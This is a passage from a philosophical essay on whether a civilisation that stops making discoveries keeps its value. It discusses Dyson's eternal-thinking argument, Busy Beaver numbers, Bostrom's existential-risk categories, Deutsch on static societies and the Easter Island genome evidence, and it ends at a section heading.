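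Nobody inside the cycle would notice the repetition. To return to exactly the same state, a mind must lose every memory of what has happened since, so it would make its old discoveries again with the same delight. This might comfort someone who cares only about personal novelty, but the physicist Freeman Dyson thought it "hardly worthwhile to be immortal" if people must eventually erase all trace of their origins to make room for new experience.

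### Thinking for ever on a finite store of energy

Dyson wanted our descendants to have endless time to think and a memory that kept growing. In *Time Without End* (1979), he argued that life could have both in a universe that expands for ever, even with a finite store of energy.

His scheme relies on thinking more slowly at lower temperatures. He assumed that a mind depends on its structure rather than on any particular material, and that a creature at half the temperature would live at half the speed without feeling any different. Each thought would take twice as long and use half as much energy, so the creature would need only a quarter of the power. A civilisation that kept getting colder could therefore keep reducing the energy it used per thought.

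The difficulty is waste heat. The heat a creature produces falls with the square of its temperature, but the most it can radiate falls with the cube, so a cold enough creature couldn't cool itself. Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which the civilisation would think for a while and then sleep while the heat radiated away.

Suppose the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake both fall in proportion to *t*^(−*p*), where *t* is time. The total amount of thinking is then proportional to ∫ *t*^(−2*p*) d*t*, and the total energy used to ∫ *t*^(−3*p*) d*t*. The thinking grows without limit if *p* is at most 1/2, and the energy stays finite if *p* is more than 1/3. With *p* = 0.4, counting from *t* = 1, the thinking adds up to 5(*t*^(0.2) − 1), which eventually passes any number, while the energy adds up to 5(1 − *t*^(−0.2)), which never reaches 5. But the thinking accumulates so slowly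 that each doubling of the total eventually takes about 32 times as long as the one before.

A mind with a fixed memory would eventually repeat itself, even if it could think forever. Digital memory needs more matter to store more bits, and the civilisation has only so much matter. Dyson therefore suggested analog memory, which stores information in a continuous quantity such as an angle. Measuring the angle more precisely gives more bits, but each extra bit requires twice the precision. In a passage that *Life in an Open Universe* quotes, he admitted that the need for unlimited memory would put "severe constraints" on how fast life could acquire permanent new knowledge.

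In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), Krauss and Starkman replied that conscious life can't last for ever in any expanding universe. They argued that a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy and information, however long it searches. They also found that a hibernating civilisation would need an alarm clock, which uses energy and would eventually break while nobody was awake to mend it.

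Computers that run slowly enough can in principle calculate with almost no waste heat, but this doesn't save Dyson's argument, because clearing a memory always produces heat and a civilisation with a finite memory has to clear some of it to make room for anything new. If it stopped clearing memory, it could only carry on with what Krauss and Starkman call "eternal reshuffling of the same data". They allow that "an existence, even nirvana" might be possible on those terms, but don't think it sensible to call it life. That is a decision about how to use the word "life", and it doesn't show that nirvana would be worthless.

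The discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating weakens Dyson's position. If a constant energy of empty space drives the acceleration, faint radiation at a fixed temperature will fill the universe forever. A civilisation can't get colder than this radiation without refrigeration, so the energy it needs for each thought stops falling, and a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts. Acceleration also carries other galaxies out of reach. According to Krauss and Starkman, everything outside our local group of galaxy clusters will be undetectable in a little over two trillion years, so astronomers would have less and less to discover.

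Dyson responded in Edge's *Is Life Analog or Digital?* that Krauss and Starkman are right if life is digital and he is right if it is analog. But *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites Dyson himself as saying that his scenario fails if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Whether it will is uncertain. According to *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009), the fate of life depends on the nature of dark energy, the unexplained cause of the acceleration, and life eventually dies out in most of the competing models. Krauss and Starkman mention that life might escape into artificially created universes, but they consider this far more speculative than the rest of their paper.

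The best guess from physics is that novelty is finite, although it could last a very long time. Krauss and Starkman put the limit on a civilisation's lifespan at more than 10⁵⁰ years.

### Minds that grow

In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky argues that insights will never run out. He begins with a reason to fear that they will. Someone solving her first Rubik's Cube learns very general ideas, such as how to combine moves into a sequence that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. The second scramble is still fun but teaches her less, and even a larger cube won't teach her anything so fundamental. The worry is that learning uses up the things there are to learn, and that smarter people use them up faster.

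Yudkowsky answers that minds can grow. A chimpanzee presumably never exhausts the Rubik's Cube, because it can't understand it. As a person learns, some problems become too easy to be interesting, but others that were impossible become merely very hard. Group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, is easier to invent after solving a Rubik's Cube. A larger brain could also grasp problems that no human can. Yudkowsky notes that the number of problems a mind of size *N* can represent grows like 2ᴺ. He thinks that even if the number of worthwhile ones grew only like *N*², no one would want to stay at one size long enough to finish them all.

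Suppose a mind of size 1,000 has a million insights within its reach and learns one a day. They last about 2,700 years. If it then doubles in size, it can reach four million, of which three million are new. Even if it now learns four times as fast, the new ones last another 2,000 years, and then it can double again.

But the mind has to keep doubling. If Krauss and Starkman are right that memory is finite, there is a largest possible mind, and even that mind must eventually repeat itself. Yudkowsky doubts that there is a limit to what a mind can understand, but a growing mind needs somewhere to store what it learns, so his argument is no more secure than Dyson's hope that memory can keep growing.

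One of his readers raised a different worry, that people may one day be able to copy insights straight from one brain to another. Learning what others already know would then take no effort, so only insights new to everyone would be fun to find. Learning the old way, while pretending the quick way didn't exist, would be no real victory. If the reader is right, this technology would destroy much of the personal novelty that children on the planet of old concerts enjoy. Every civilisation would also use up its discoveries faster, because each insight would delight only one person. The planet could avoid this by not adopting the technology, and plenty of people now enjoy crosswords whose answers they could look up.

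### Facts that no formula predicts

Growing minds also need something left to find, and Yudkowsky uses a problem about Turing machines to suggest that there always will be. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a fixed number of internal states that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a short table of rules. If every machine that has *n* states and uses only 0s and 1s is started on a blank tape, some eventually stop and others run for ever. The *n*th Busy Beaver value is the largest number of steps taken by any machine that stops.

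No single program can compute all these values. If one could, we could find out whether any given machine ever stops by running it for the Busy Beaver number of steps. A machine still running after that would never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every machine. Yudkowsky takes this to suggest that larger machines keep showing new kinds of behaviour, which nobody could deduce from the smaller ones or sum up in a general rule. He calls the argument suggestive rather than conclusive.

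When he wrote in 2008, mathematicians had proved the first four values, which are 1, 6, 21 and 107. They believed the fifth was 47,176,870 and knew that the sixth had at least 2,880 digits. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that the fifth value is 47,176,870. The computer scientist Allen Brady had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this. Most of the contributors had no academic post. They used a proof-checking program, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that a second version of the proof, in a different checking language, was completed in July 2026.

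Since 2022, the bound on the sixth value has been a tower of powers, 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10 and so on, with at least fifteen 10s. Someone who carved one of the bound's digits into every atom in the cosmos would run out of atoms before making measurable progress (Quanta Magazine, 2025). In June 2025, a contributor known as mxdys raised the tower to more than eleven million 10s, and nine days later found a bound so large that nobody could write out even the height of its tower. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, that record still stood at the end of October 2026, with 1,303 machines undecided.

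### Whether the new facts are insights

Larger numbers aren't necessarily deeper discoveries. To find the fifth value, Blanchard and colleagues had to establish whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever stops. Each answer was a new fact, but general methods settled huge families of machines at once, and only 13 machines needed their own proofs. Most of the other answers taught people no more than learning that 845 times 109 is 92,105, which is Yudkowsky's example of the kind of truth that might be left once the good ones have been discovered.

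The 13 exceptions are more interesting. One machine settles into a loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps of apparent chaos, and another counts in a system based on the Fibonacci numbers. Blanchard and colleagues compare them to deep-sea creatures that people could find only by exploring.

Larger machines seem to supply more cases like these. There are about 33 billion six-state machines to check, roughly 180 times as many as before, and contributors had written about 2,000 individual proofs by the time of the 2025 paper, roughly 150 times as many. This is some support for Yudkowsky. But a general method found later may settle machines that now need their own proofs. BusyBeaverWiki describes a new one that settled 113 of 1,534 remaining machines the first time mxdys tried it, and this is closer to a single insight than to 113 separate ones.

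A six-state machine called Antihydra shows the difference between a fact and an insight. It works through a list of numbers that starts with 8. To get the next number, it multiplies an even number by 3/2, or multiplies an odd number by 3, subtracts 1 and halves the result. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. The machine stops only if the odd numbers in the list ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. On a simple probabilistic estimate, the chance of this is one in a number with more than 224 million digits. Hardly anyone can seriously doubt that the machine runs forever, but people still want a proof, presumably because it would teach them something about numbers that the answer alone doesn't.

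Some of the later facts may be out of reach. One 748-state machine stops only if the standard axioms of set theory are inconsistent, so if those axioms are consistent, nobody can use them to prove the 748th value. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that no fixed body of knowledge covers everything. But an insight is no use to a civilisation that can never reach it, and he admits that noticing each new champion would take unimaginably long.

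The reader who worried about people copying insights between brains also couldn't see how solving "the n-th random irrelevant mathematical problem" would be better than making the *n*th table leg. Yudkowsky had expected people to say that an eternity of slightly larger Turing machines didn't sound like an adventure, and replied that he was addressing only one part of what makes life fun. That is reasonable, but it means the Busy Beaver can't show that the other parts are endless, and new kinds of music or friendship might run out even if new mathematics never does.

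Suppose one person in each generation on the planet of old concerts proved whether another Turing machine halts. Strictly speaking, the planet would no longer be a steady-state utopia, because it would keep making discoveries. But if it was worth no more than an empty world before, it is hard to believe that one person's hobby would make it worth having. Someone who values novelty will say that the discoveries have to matter more than this. However, the more they have to matter, the weaker the Busy Beaver is as evidence that there are infinitely many of them.

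Even an infinite supply of novelty might have only finite value. If each new insight were worth half as much as the one before, all of them together would be worth only twice as much as the first. So discovery could continue forever and still reach a point after which it added almost no value.

### When is there enough?

If the novelty worth having is finite, someone who believes that repeats add no value could consistently accept that no future is worth continuing forever. A civilisation might come to a natural end, as a novel does. But then even the most creative civilisation possible would eventually stagnate, so stagnation isn't a special disaster that wiser people could have avoided. The people in that civilisation might still be in love, bringing up children and laughing over dinner, and anyone who holds this view would have to say that nothing of value would be lost if it all stopped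 that night.

She could keep the equal-loss claim for civilisations that stop making discoveries early. If value is proportional to years of discovery and the best future has 10⁵⁰ of them, a planet that stopped after a million years has only 10⁻⁴⁴ of the best future's value. But this assumes that important discoveries continue at the same rate for 10⁵⁰ years. If most of them come early, as Bostrom expects, the planet may already have made a large share of them.

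A defender of endless novelty might hope that the supply of novelty is infinite. The value of an ordinary evening in the very distant future would then depend on whether dark energy stays constant. It seems odd that two friends would need to know this to tell whether their next evening together was worth having.

The remaining option is to accept that finite novelty is enough, and that a civilisation which has found most of what is worth finding can go on living well with it. I think this is much easier to believe, but it gives up the idea that a good future needs unending discovery. The objection to the planet of old concerts is then that it stopped discovering things too soon. Its people have finished physics, and they may have more good music than anyone could hear in ninety years. A critic would have to say what else they should have found first, and why their lives are not worth continuing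 without it.

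## A comfortable civilisation that never advances further

Writers on existential risk hold that a civilisation should discover nearly everything technology can do before it stops advancing. By Bostrom's definition, a society that gets permanently stuck before that point has suffered an existential catastrophe, however pleasant life in it may be. The definition therefore puts some steady-state utopias in the same category as human extinction.

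### How survivors came to be classed with the dead

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He called a risk terminal if it would kill its victims or leave them with radically and irreversibly less potential to live the life they aspire to. A fatal car crash and a life sentence in prison are both terminal for one person. An existential risk is a terminal risk to all of humanity, one that could annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

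This concern applies only to permanent stagnation. A stifling religious or cultural era could cover the whole Earth and still count as endurable if people eventually came out of it.

Bostrom originally divided existential risks into four classes, only one of which required a sudden end. In a bang, intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into anything beyond present humanity. In a shriek, people do get beyond it, but reach only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation gradually loses the things we value, or achieves them only to a minuscule degree.

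The comparison with a life sentence explains why Bostrom grouped these outcomes together, but it doesn't fit the planet of old concerts very well. Prisoners want to get out, whereas most people on the planet already have the sort of life they want. Another of his examples, severe and permanent brain injury, fits better, because an injured person may be content and still have lost a great deal. But we usually judge that loss by what the person used to be able to do, or what other people can do. No one on the planet has ever been able to do more, so a critic has to compare its people with beings who might have existed instead.

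In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens premature extinction or "the permanent and drastic destruction" of life's potential for desirable development. He also replaced the noises with four classes based on technological maturity, the near-complete control over nature that people have in his solved world:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
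- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches it.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches it, but in a way that is dismally and irreparably flawed.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches it with good prospects and then ruins them for ever.

### Two planets with the same concerts

The planet of old concerts is probably a case of permanent stagnation. Its people have a complete theory of physics, but they die at about ninety and live on one world, which suggests that they never built most of the technology that physics makes possible.

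Suppose the people of a second planet learnt to stop ageing and to settle other stars, but decided after a few centuries of thought that they preferred to live for ninety years and play string quartets. Daily life would be identical on the two planets. But the second planet would have reached technological maturity, so its plateau wouldn't be stagnation in Bostrom's sense, and would be an existential catastrophe only if it counted as badly flawed.

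Going by the description of a whimper, a steady-state utopia would be flawed enough to count as an existential catastrophe if it achieved only a minuscule part of what was possible. But then we have to know how far it falls short of the best future before we can classify it, and that shortfall is what the equal-loss claim is about. It is therefore circular to argue that an unchanging utopia must be nearly as bad as extinction because both are existential catastrophes.

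Bostrom's test also doesn't measure novelty. A society that never got beyond windmills but composed new kinds of music for a million years would be permanently stagnant by his definition, even though it was never a steady-state utopia.

The definition is unclear in other ways. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* asks how much potential has to be destroyed, and whether a catastrophe has to be a particular event or even look catastrophic. On the first planet, for example, discovery may have ended when an elderly physicist retired and nobody applied for her job. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) considers whether to define such a catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value. The choice matters for the second planet. Its people have kept their potential, because they could start exploring again tomorrow, but if they are almost certain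 never to do so, they may have lost most of the expected value.

### The arithmetic of equal loss

Suppose extinction is worth 0 and a steady-state utopia is worth 1,000. The loss from staying at the utopia depends on the value of the best possible future (the ceiling).

| Ceiling | Loss from extinction | Loss from a steady-state utopia | Utopia's loss as a share of extinction's |
|---|---|---|---|
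| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 999,000 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1,100 | 1,100 | 100 | 9% |

The equal-loss claim is true for practical purposes in the first row and false in the third. But in every row the utopia is better than extinction by the value of everything it contains, so even a very high ceiling does not support the zero-value claim.

The ceiling also matters only to people who might still reach it. If a civilisation has lost every chance of the best future and must choose between a steady state and extinction, it would lose 1,000 by choosing extinction, whatever the ceiling used to be.

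Forethought, a research organisation, describes a case that can be used to test the first row of the table. In its "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people live in wonderful happiness and freedom, with many cultures to choose from and the natural world restored. Suppose they could give this up for a 0.1 per cent chance of an even better future and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. If the utopia is worth 1,000 and the better future 1,000,000, the two options have equal expected value. Forethought's researchers report a common-sense intuition that no future could be good enough to justify the gamble. If they are right, the ceiling on a future's value is less than a thousand times the value of the utopia.

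Science still advances in common-sense utopia, so it isn't a steady state. But if science stopped advancing and everything else stayed the same, I doubt that many people who refused the first gamble would accept it.

But they might be refusing because they dislike risk, or because they don't think anyone has the right to gamble with a hundred billion lives. Forethought offers another choice that avoids both problems. A person can have either ten years that are continuously as good as the best experiences of her life, or three days of the best possible experience followed by the rest of the ten years in a condition no better than unconsciousness. Three days is a little less than a thousandth of ten years. Forethought thinks the ten years are better, or not clearly worse, which suggests that the best possible experience isn't more than about a thousand times as good as the best we know.

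We may just be bad at imagining how much better life could be. We did not evolve to be as happy as possible. Forethought suggests that agony is so much easier to produce than rapture because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a minute, by being eaten, but cannot gain nearly as much in that time. Other kinds of mind might have joys as intense as our worst pains. Toby Ord, quoted in Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* (2023), similarly thinks it unlikely that one species of ape has come anywhere near the maximum quality of life after a few thousand years of civilisation.

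This is a good reason to think the ceiling might be very high, but a weaker reason to want endless discovery, because a civilisation could reach the ceiling and stay there. The extreme joys that people report don't depend on historical novelty either. Forethought quotes Bertrand Russell, who said he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. People fell in love long before Russell did, and they still do on the planet of old concerts.

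### Futures between the best and the worthless

If every likely future were either close to the best or close to worthless, it would make sense to put the unchanging utopia in one of those groups. Bostrom suggested that likely futures may divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. This would support Maxipok, his rule of thumb that people acting for the impartial good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought argues against both Maxipok and the idea that likely futures divide this way.

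In its main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but its authoritarian control and the loss of diversity would make the future permanently 5 per cent less valuable. If *V* is the value of the future if humanity survives without this government, refusing it has an expected value of 0.99*V* and accepting it 0.95*V*. Maxipok favours accepting because a 5 per cent loss isn't drastic, but refusing has the higher expected value.

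We can adapt the example to a treaty that ends all research for ever but removes a risk of extinction *r*. Suppose the steady state that follows is worth a share *s* of the future people would have if they survived without the treaty. Signing is better if *s* is greater than 1 − *r*. If the risk is 1 per cent, the steady state must keep more than 99 per cent of the value, and few people who care about discovery would sign. If the risk is 60 per cent, it must keep more than 40 per cent. According to the zero-value claim, *s* is 0, so people should refuse to sign even if humanity had a 99 per cent chance of dying out without the treaty.

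If the risk of extinction were 99 per cent, most people would sign to save their own lives. To set that motive aside, suppose the danger is future infertility, which wouldn't shorten anyone's life. I think most people would still sign and would be right to, assuming a society without research could survive. The physicist David Deutsch doubts that it could. People who signed would be treating a steady state as worth at least a hundredth as much as continued progress.

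Forethought considers three defences of the claim that futures fall into two groups, and they have very different implications for the planet of old concerts. The first is that any civilisation that is good enough will gradually improve until it is close to the best. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might never care what is good, or might avoid finding out in case it changed his plans. A lasting steady-state utopia would be another counterexample, though its people are decent and have simply stopped advancing.

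The second defence is that value has an upper limit. If the limit is low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it, the planet is probably near it too, and the equal-loss claim is false. The third is that the best way of using matter and energy is over a thousand times better than nearly all other ways people are likely to use them. In that case the planet is almost certainly a failure, as is nearly every other future anyone has described, including most of those full of discoveries. Forethought is agnostic about the third idea and finds none of the defences convincing.

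It adds that different groups may divide up the future's resources, with some stars going to people who want to explore for ever and others to people who want the old concerts. Even if only the explorers achieved anything close to the best outcome, the value of the whole future could fall anywhere between that of a future with only concerts and that of a future with only exploration, depending on the explorers' share of the stars.

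### Being unsure how high the ceiling is

Nobody knows the ceiling, and averaging over the possibilities can give different answers from the same beliefs, depending on which quantity we hold fixed. Suppose someone thinks the ceiling is equally likely to be 2,000 or 1,000,000. If she takes the planet to be worth 1,000 in both cases, the best future is worth 501,000 on average. The planet has only about 0.2 per cent of that, so the equal-loss claim looks true. If she instead takes the best future to be worth 1 in both cases, the planet is worth 0.5 in one case and 0.001 in the other. That averages about 0.25, so the equal-loss claim looks false.

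Forethought lists several methods for comparing value across moral theories, including versions of these two, and reports that philosophers disagree about which is correct and even about whether such comparisons are meaningful. It also identifies a danger in methods like the first. If she gave even a one-in-a-thousand chance to a ceiling of ten billion, that alone would add ten million to the average, about twenty times as much as the other two together. She could then make the planet look as close to worthless as she liked by giving some chance to higher and higher ceilings. This seems to me a good reason not to rely much on the equal-loss claim.

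### The thought that humanity isn't finished yet

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett had a different reason for regretting extinction. He didn't believe the happiness of possible people gives anyone a reason to create them, so he couldn't object that extinction would prevent trillions of happy lives. But he wrote in 1978 that human history had been an exciting story and it would be a shame if it stopped soon, with some of its long-term projects unfinished. He regarded this as a personal preference and didn't expect other people to share it.

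Knutzen thinks Bennett gave up too easily, and tries to turn the preference into a reason. He distinguishes perpetuation-value, which people realise by keeping something good going, from progress-value, which they realise by completing a worthwhile project or getting closer to doing so. Science has progress-value because it has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, which makes it telic in Setiya's terms. Knutzen assumes that art has no such goal, and cites Picasso's supposed remark, after visiting the cave paintings at Lascaux, that artists had learnt nothing in twelve thousand years.

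He adds that finishing something isn't valuable just because someone started it. Completing a pointless project doesn't make it any better. People can also share in an achievement without living to see it completed. In a relay race that lasted several lifetimes, the early runners would win along with the last one, even though they died before it ended.

Knutzen thinks this kind of progress could matter even if it didn't make anyone better off. He contrasts science with a human chain of lights that would look beautiful from space but that no one will ever see from there. Forming the chain would be pointless, but he thinks science matters because understanding nature is worth having, and because people can take part in the work and find meaning in it. Even if future people's welfare would be the same with or without a unified theory of the physical forces, finding one seems to him to make the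 future more meaningful.

He also describes a future very close to the planet of old concerts. A million years from now, physical limits have ended cultural progress, but people still enjoy friendship, make art and contemplate the quantum world. Knutzen says their lives could be full of meaning, but the future would lack another kind of meaning because culture would no longer change in interesting and progressive ways. A critic of the planet needs to identify an impersonal loss like this one.

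### Business finished and business abandoned

Progress-value is a better explanation than any ceiling of why people compare stagnation with extinction. Suppose a civilisation permanently gives up science in 2100, with half of nature still unexplained. It loses all the progress-value still to come, exactly as much as if an asteroid had killed everyone that year. If only progress mattered, the two outcomes would be equally bad.

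But if the civilisation keeps going and finishes the work, a steady state that begins at that point loses no progress-value. Progress-value is limited, because people can't get any closer to completing a project they have already completed. The planet's people finished physics ten thousand years ago, and by this standard finishing it was their greatest achievement. A neighbouring planet might have the same concerts and the same ninety-year lives but have closed its laboratories out of laziness. We could reasonably admire the first planet and regret the second, even though daily life looks the same on both.

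It is less clear that a civilisation could ever finish everything. Knutzen allows that people may add new projects, and that nature may be too hard for finite minds to understand completely. Mathematics may have no end, as the Busy Beaver problem suggests. If physical limits stop people before they finish, as in his million-year example, their business stays incomplete, but extinction would no longer prevent any progress because no more would be possible.

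This will not satisfy anyone who wants discovery to last as long as possible, rather than to succeed. Handfield argues in *A good exit* that such a person "fetishizes the gradient". He compares a history in which people discover chemical elements over a very long period with one in which they discover more of them in much less time. It is hard to believe that the first is better because progress lasted longer. Handfield finds it more plausible to value the highest level people ever reach, although he isn't convinced by that view either. Handfield and Knutzen both treat continual discovery as a means to an end, so a civilisation that has reached that end doesn't need more of it.

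If the highest achievement is all that counts, people who have reached a permanent plateau have no reason to go on. Handfield notes that Thomas Hurka's version of this view may even favour stopping, because later, lesser achievements can spoil a record. Hurka's example is the boxer Muhammad Ali, whose career many people think would have been better without his last two fights. This is a poor comparison for a steady state, in which the standard of achievement doesn't fall. It is also an odd way to think about a population, because leaving out Ali's last fights would remove only a small part of one life, while ending a civilisation would rule out whole lives that people would have enjoyed.

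Knutzen accepts that his own view has the same gap, since it gives no reason to think extinction would be bad where no valuable collective tasks remain. As a complete theory, it would imply the stopping claim for any civilisation that had finished its work, but he doesn't offer it as one. He thinks extinction would be bad for several reasons, and he finds it plausible that creating a happy person benefits that person, which would be at least a weak reason to do it. People on the planet would still have that reason in its ten-thousandth year.

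Bennett rejected it, but someone who agrees with him can still object to ending the planet because of what its living people care about. According to Knutzen, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler holds that part of valuing something is wanting it to last, and that this is partly why people need humanity to have a future. Knutzen points out that, on this view, culture might as well stay the same indefinitely. Handfield considers the frustration of the last generation's projects the most powerful reason to delay extinction. He grants that some generation has to be the last, but each one has this reason when its turn comes. A cellist on the planet who has spent forty years teaching children to play would have it too, and she could want her pupils to have pupils of their own without hoping that any of them would write something new.

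## Whether a society that stops discovering can survive

The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that a society which stops creating knowledge will sooner or later meet a problem it can't solve. If he is right, a steady-state utopia leads to literal extinction, however good life in it is. H. G. Wells had a similar worry when he wrote that nothing endures, but Deutsch also explains how societies stay the same and why he thinks this is dangerous.

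### Ideas that spread by preventing criticism

A meme, in Richard Dawkins's original sense, is an idea that people copy from one another. *Memes (Deutsch)*, a set of notes on the book, explains that Deutsch divides memes into two kinds. A rational meme, such as a bread recipe that bakers test and adjust, spreads because people examine it and find it a good explanation, so criticism can improve it. An anti-rational meme spreads by disabling people's ability to criticise it, through taboos, fear or social pressure. An example is a rule that only one recipe is holy and that asking why is wicked.

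Anti-rational memes sustain what Deutsch calls static societies. *Why Most Civilizations Fail, Part 3* (Capitalism Magazine, 2026) restates his argument that people in these societies live as their grandparents did and punish innovation. Eliason's *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* quotes a passage in which Deutsch traces all progress to the search for good explanations. A society that suppresses criticism can't carry on this search, so when a new disease arrives, it has only the remedies it inherited. According to Wilson's (2024) comments for a reading group, Deutsch expects that there will always be new problems and that people can solve them if they face them openly. No one can foresee all these problems, so a society can't make itself safe by working out every answer before it stops discovering.

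The planet of old concerts isn't obviously static in Deutsch's sense. Its people may have stopped making discoveries because they could find nothing left to discover, and they may still let children argue with their teachers. If a new disease appeared, no taboo would prevent a doctor from looking for a cure.

Free and curious children tend to invent things, so when nothing has changed on the planet for ten thousand years, Deutsch could reasonably suspect that somebody is stopping them. If parents had to frighten their children out of having new ideas, the planet wouldn't be full of excellent lives. Anyone who defends it as a utopia therefore has to say that there is nothing left to discover, which Deutsch would deny.

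### Sparta, Athens and Easter Island

Deutsch's main historical examples are Athens, which he considers dynamic, and Sparta, which he considers static. According to Dargo (2021), in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, he thinks the next dynamic society began to emerge only with the European Enlightenment. The two cities don't clearly show which kind of society survives better. Sparta won the Peloponnesian War and ended the Athenian golden age, but stasis didn't protect it for long, since Thebes broke its power about thirty years later.

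Easter Island, more than 2,000 miles from South America, seems to fit his argument better. The islanders cut down their forests to move their great statues, build houses and canoes, and burn their dead. In Dargo's summary, when this caused serious problems, they tried to build more and bigger statues. In the best-known version of the story, the population then collapsed.

Geneticists have since found strong evidence against the collapse. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact* (2024) reconstructed the island's population history from the remains of 15 people who lived there within the past 500 years. A collapse in the 1600s should have left a genetic bottleneck, a sharp loss of diversity caused by having few ancestors. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that the researchers found none. Their analysis suggests that a small population grew steadily until the 1860s,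 when Peruvian slave raiders took a third of the islanders. Smithsonian Magazine's *Easter Island's Ancient Population Never Faced Ecological Collapse, Suggests Another Study* reports that Kathrin Nägele, an archaeogeneticist who wrote a commentary on the work, called it the final nail in the coffin of the collapse story.

We can't learn from the genomes why people built the statues or whether they should have cut down fewer trees. Deutsch could still say that the islanders handled their problems badly, but he can't use them as an example of a society that died as a result. The slave raids support a different version of his argument, in which a society that stops advancing is vulnerable to outsiders who haven't stopped. That is a serious danger for an island, but not for a world that no outsiders can reach.

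The old story was about the collapse of one society, but humanity as a whole has lasted a very long time with tools that hardly changed. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that humanity's risk of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 per year, based on the record of large natural catastrophes and on how long other mammal species typically survive. At that rate, a species that never learnt to destroy itself could expect to last at least 870,000 years. So stasis isn't especially deadly in itself, although it would be if people stopped discovering while their own technology endangered them.

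### Surviving and being worth something

Deutsch makes a claim about survival and a claim about value, and people can accept either without the other. Kagach's *The Beginning of Infinity Handbook* quotes passages that support each. In one, Deutsch says the only rational policy is to judge institutions and ways of life by how well they correct mistakes, which includes recovering from disasters. In another, he says that in a desirable future people "progress from misconception to ever better (less mistaken) misconception".

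The first passage gives even people who care only about survival a reason to want discovery. The second is about what kind of future is worth wanting, and it would need a separate defence even if every static society had perished. Discovery could be necessary for survival without being what makes a future worth wanting, just as a city needs firefighting but isn't worth living in because of it.

Deutsch also admits that progress is precarious, a journey whose every step is "unsustainable until it is redeemed by the next". A society that runs on coal, for example, has to replace it before it does too much damage. This is a good argument against stopping halfway, but it also means that each discovery can create a new danger.

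### When the discovery is the danger

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers whether some level of technology would almost certainly devastate any civilisation that reached it without much stronger government. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, as *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* explains. White balls are technologies that greatly benefit people, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. In one of his thought experiments, nuclear weapons are easy to make. If even a few people in a million wanted to use them, ordinary policing couldn't stop them all.

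Deutsch criticises this kind of caution. In a passage quoted in *The beginning of infinity optimism* (2017), he describes a pessimistic civilisation as one that thinks it immoral to behave in untested ways because it doesn't see that the benefits might outweigh the risks. This is a fair criticism of a society that bans new foods or new music, but it is less convincing when applied to black balls, because a society has to survive its mistakes to learn from them.

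Bostrom's hypothesis applies only to a civilisation that stays in what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, among other things, states can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns. Bostrom doesn't conclude that people should stop inventing things, but he thinks that making a vulnerable world stable would in general take far more preventive policing and global governance than exist now. Many people would see that as a serious drawback, and a society that needed constant surveillance might not be much of a utopia.

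The "devastation" in his hypothesis can also fall far short of extinction. He defines it as anything at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of the world's population, or more than halving global output for over a decade. A civilisation could recover from losses on that scale.

A society that stops discovering can avoid finding new technologies that could destroy it, but it keeps any dangerous knowledge it already has. The planet's people have a complete theory of physics, which presumably includes the knowledge needed to build a hydrogen bomb. They are safe only if hardly anyone wants to build one or if others can stop those who do.

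### When a dangerous period is worth going through

Three hypothetical societies can show when discovery helps. The first is static and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year. The second keeps making discoveries, which gives it a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 for 500 years and 1 in a million afterwards. The third also keeps making discoveries, but its risk stays at 1 in 1,000.

If the yearly risk is constant, a society's average lifespan in years is one divided by that risk, so the static society lasts 10,000 years on average. The second society has a 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, chance of surviving its dangerous period, and can then expect to last another million years. Its average lifespan, including the dangerous period, is about 607,000 years.

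| Society | Average lifespan in years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 10,000 | 37% |
| Discovering, risk falls | 607,000 | 60% |
| Discovering, risk never falls | 1,000 | 0.005% |

The answer depends on whether discovery eventually lowers risk, which people deciding whether to stop wouldn't know. Suppose they think there is a probability *q* that the risk will fall after 500 years, and that otherwise it never will. Continuing to make discoveries gives their society a longer average lifespan than stopping if *q* is more than about 1.5 per cent. But it gives them a better chance of lasting 10,000 years only if *q* is more than about 61 per cent. The first threshold is so much lower because even a small chance of lasting a million years greatly raises the average.

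For about the first 5,000 years, the static society is more likely to still exist than the one that keeps discovering, even though the latter's risk falls over time. A person who cares mainly about her great-grandchildren would therefore have good reason to choose stasis.

### Why danger might fall as people get richer

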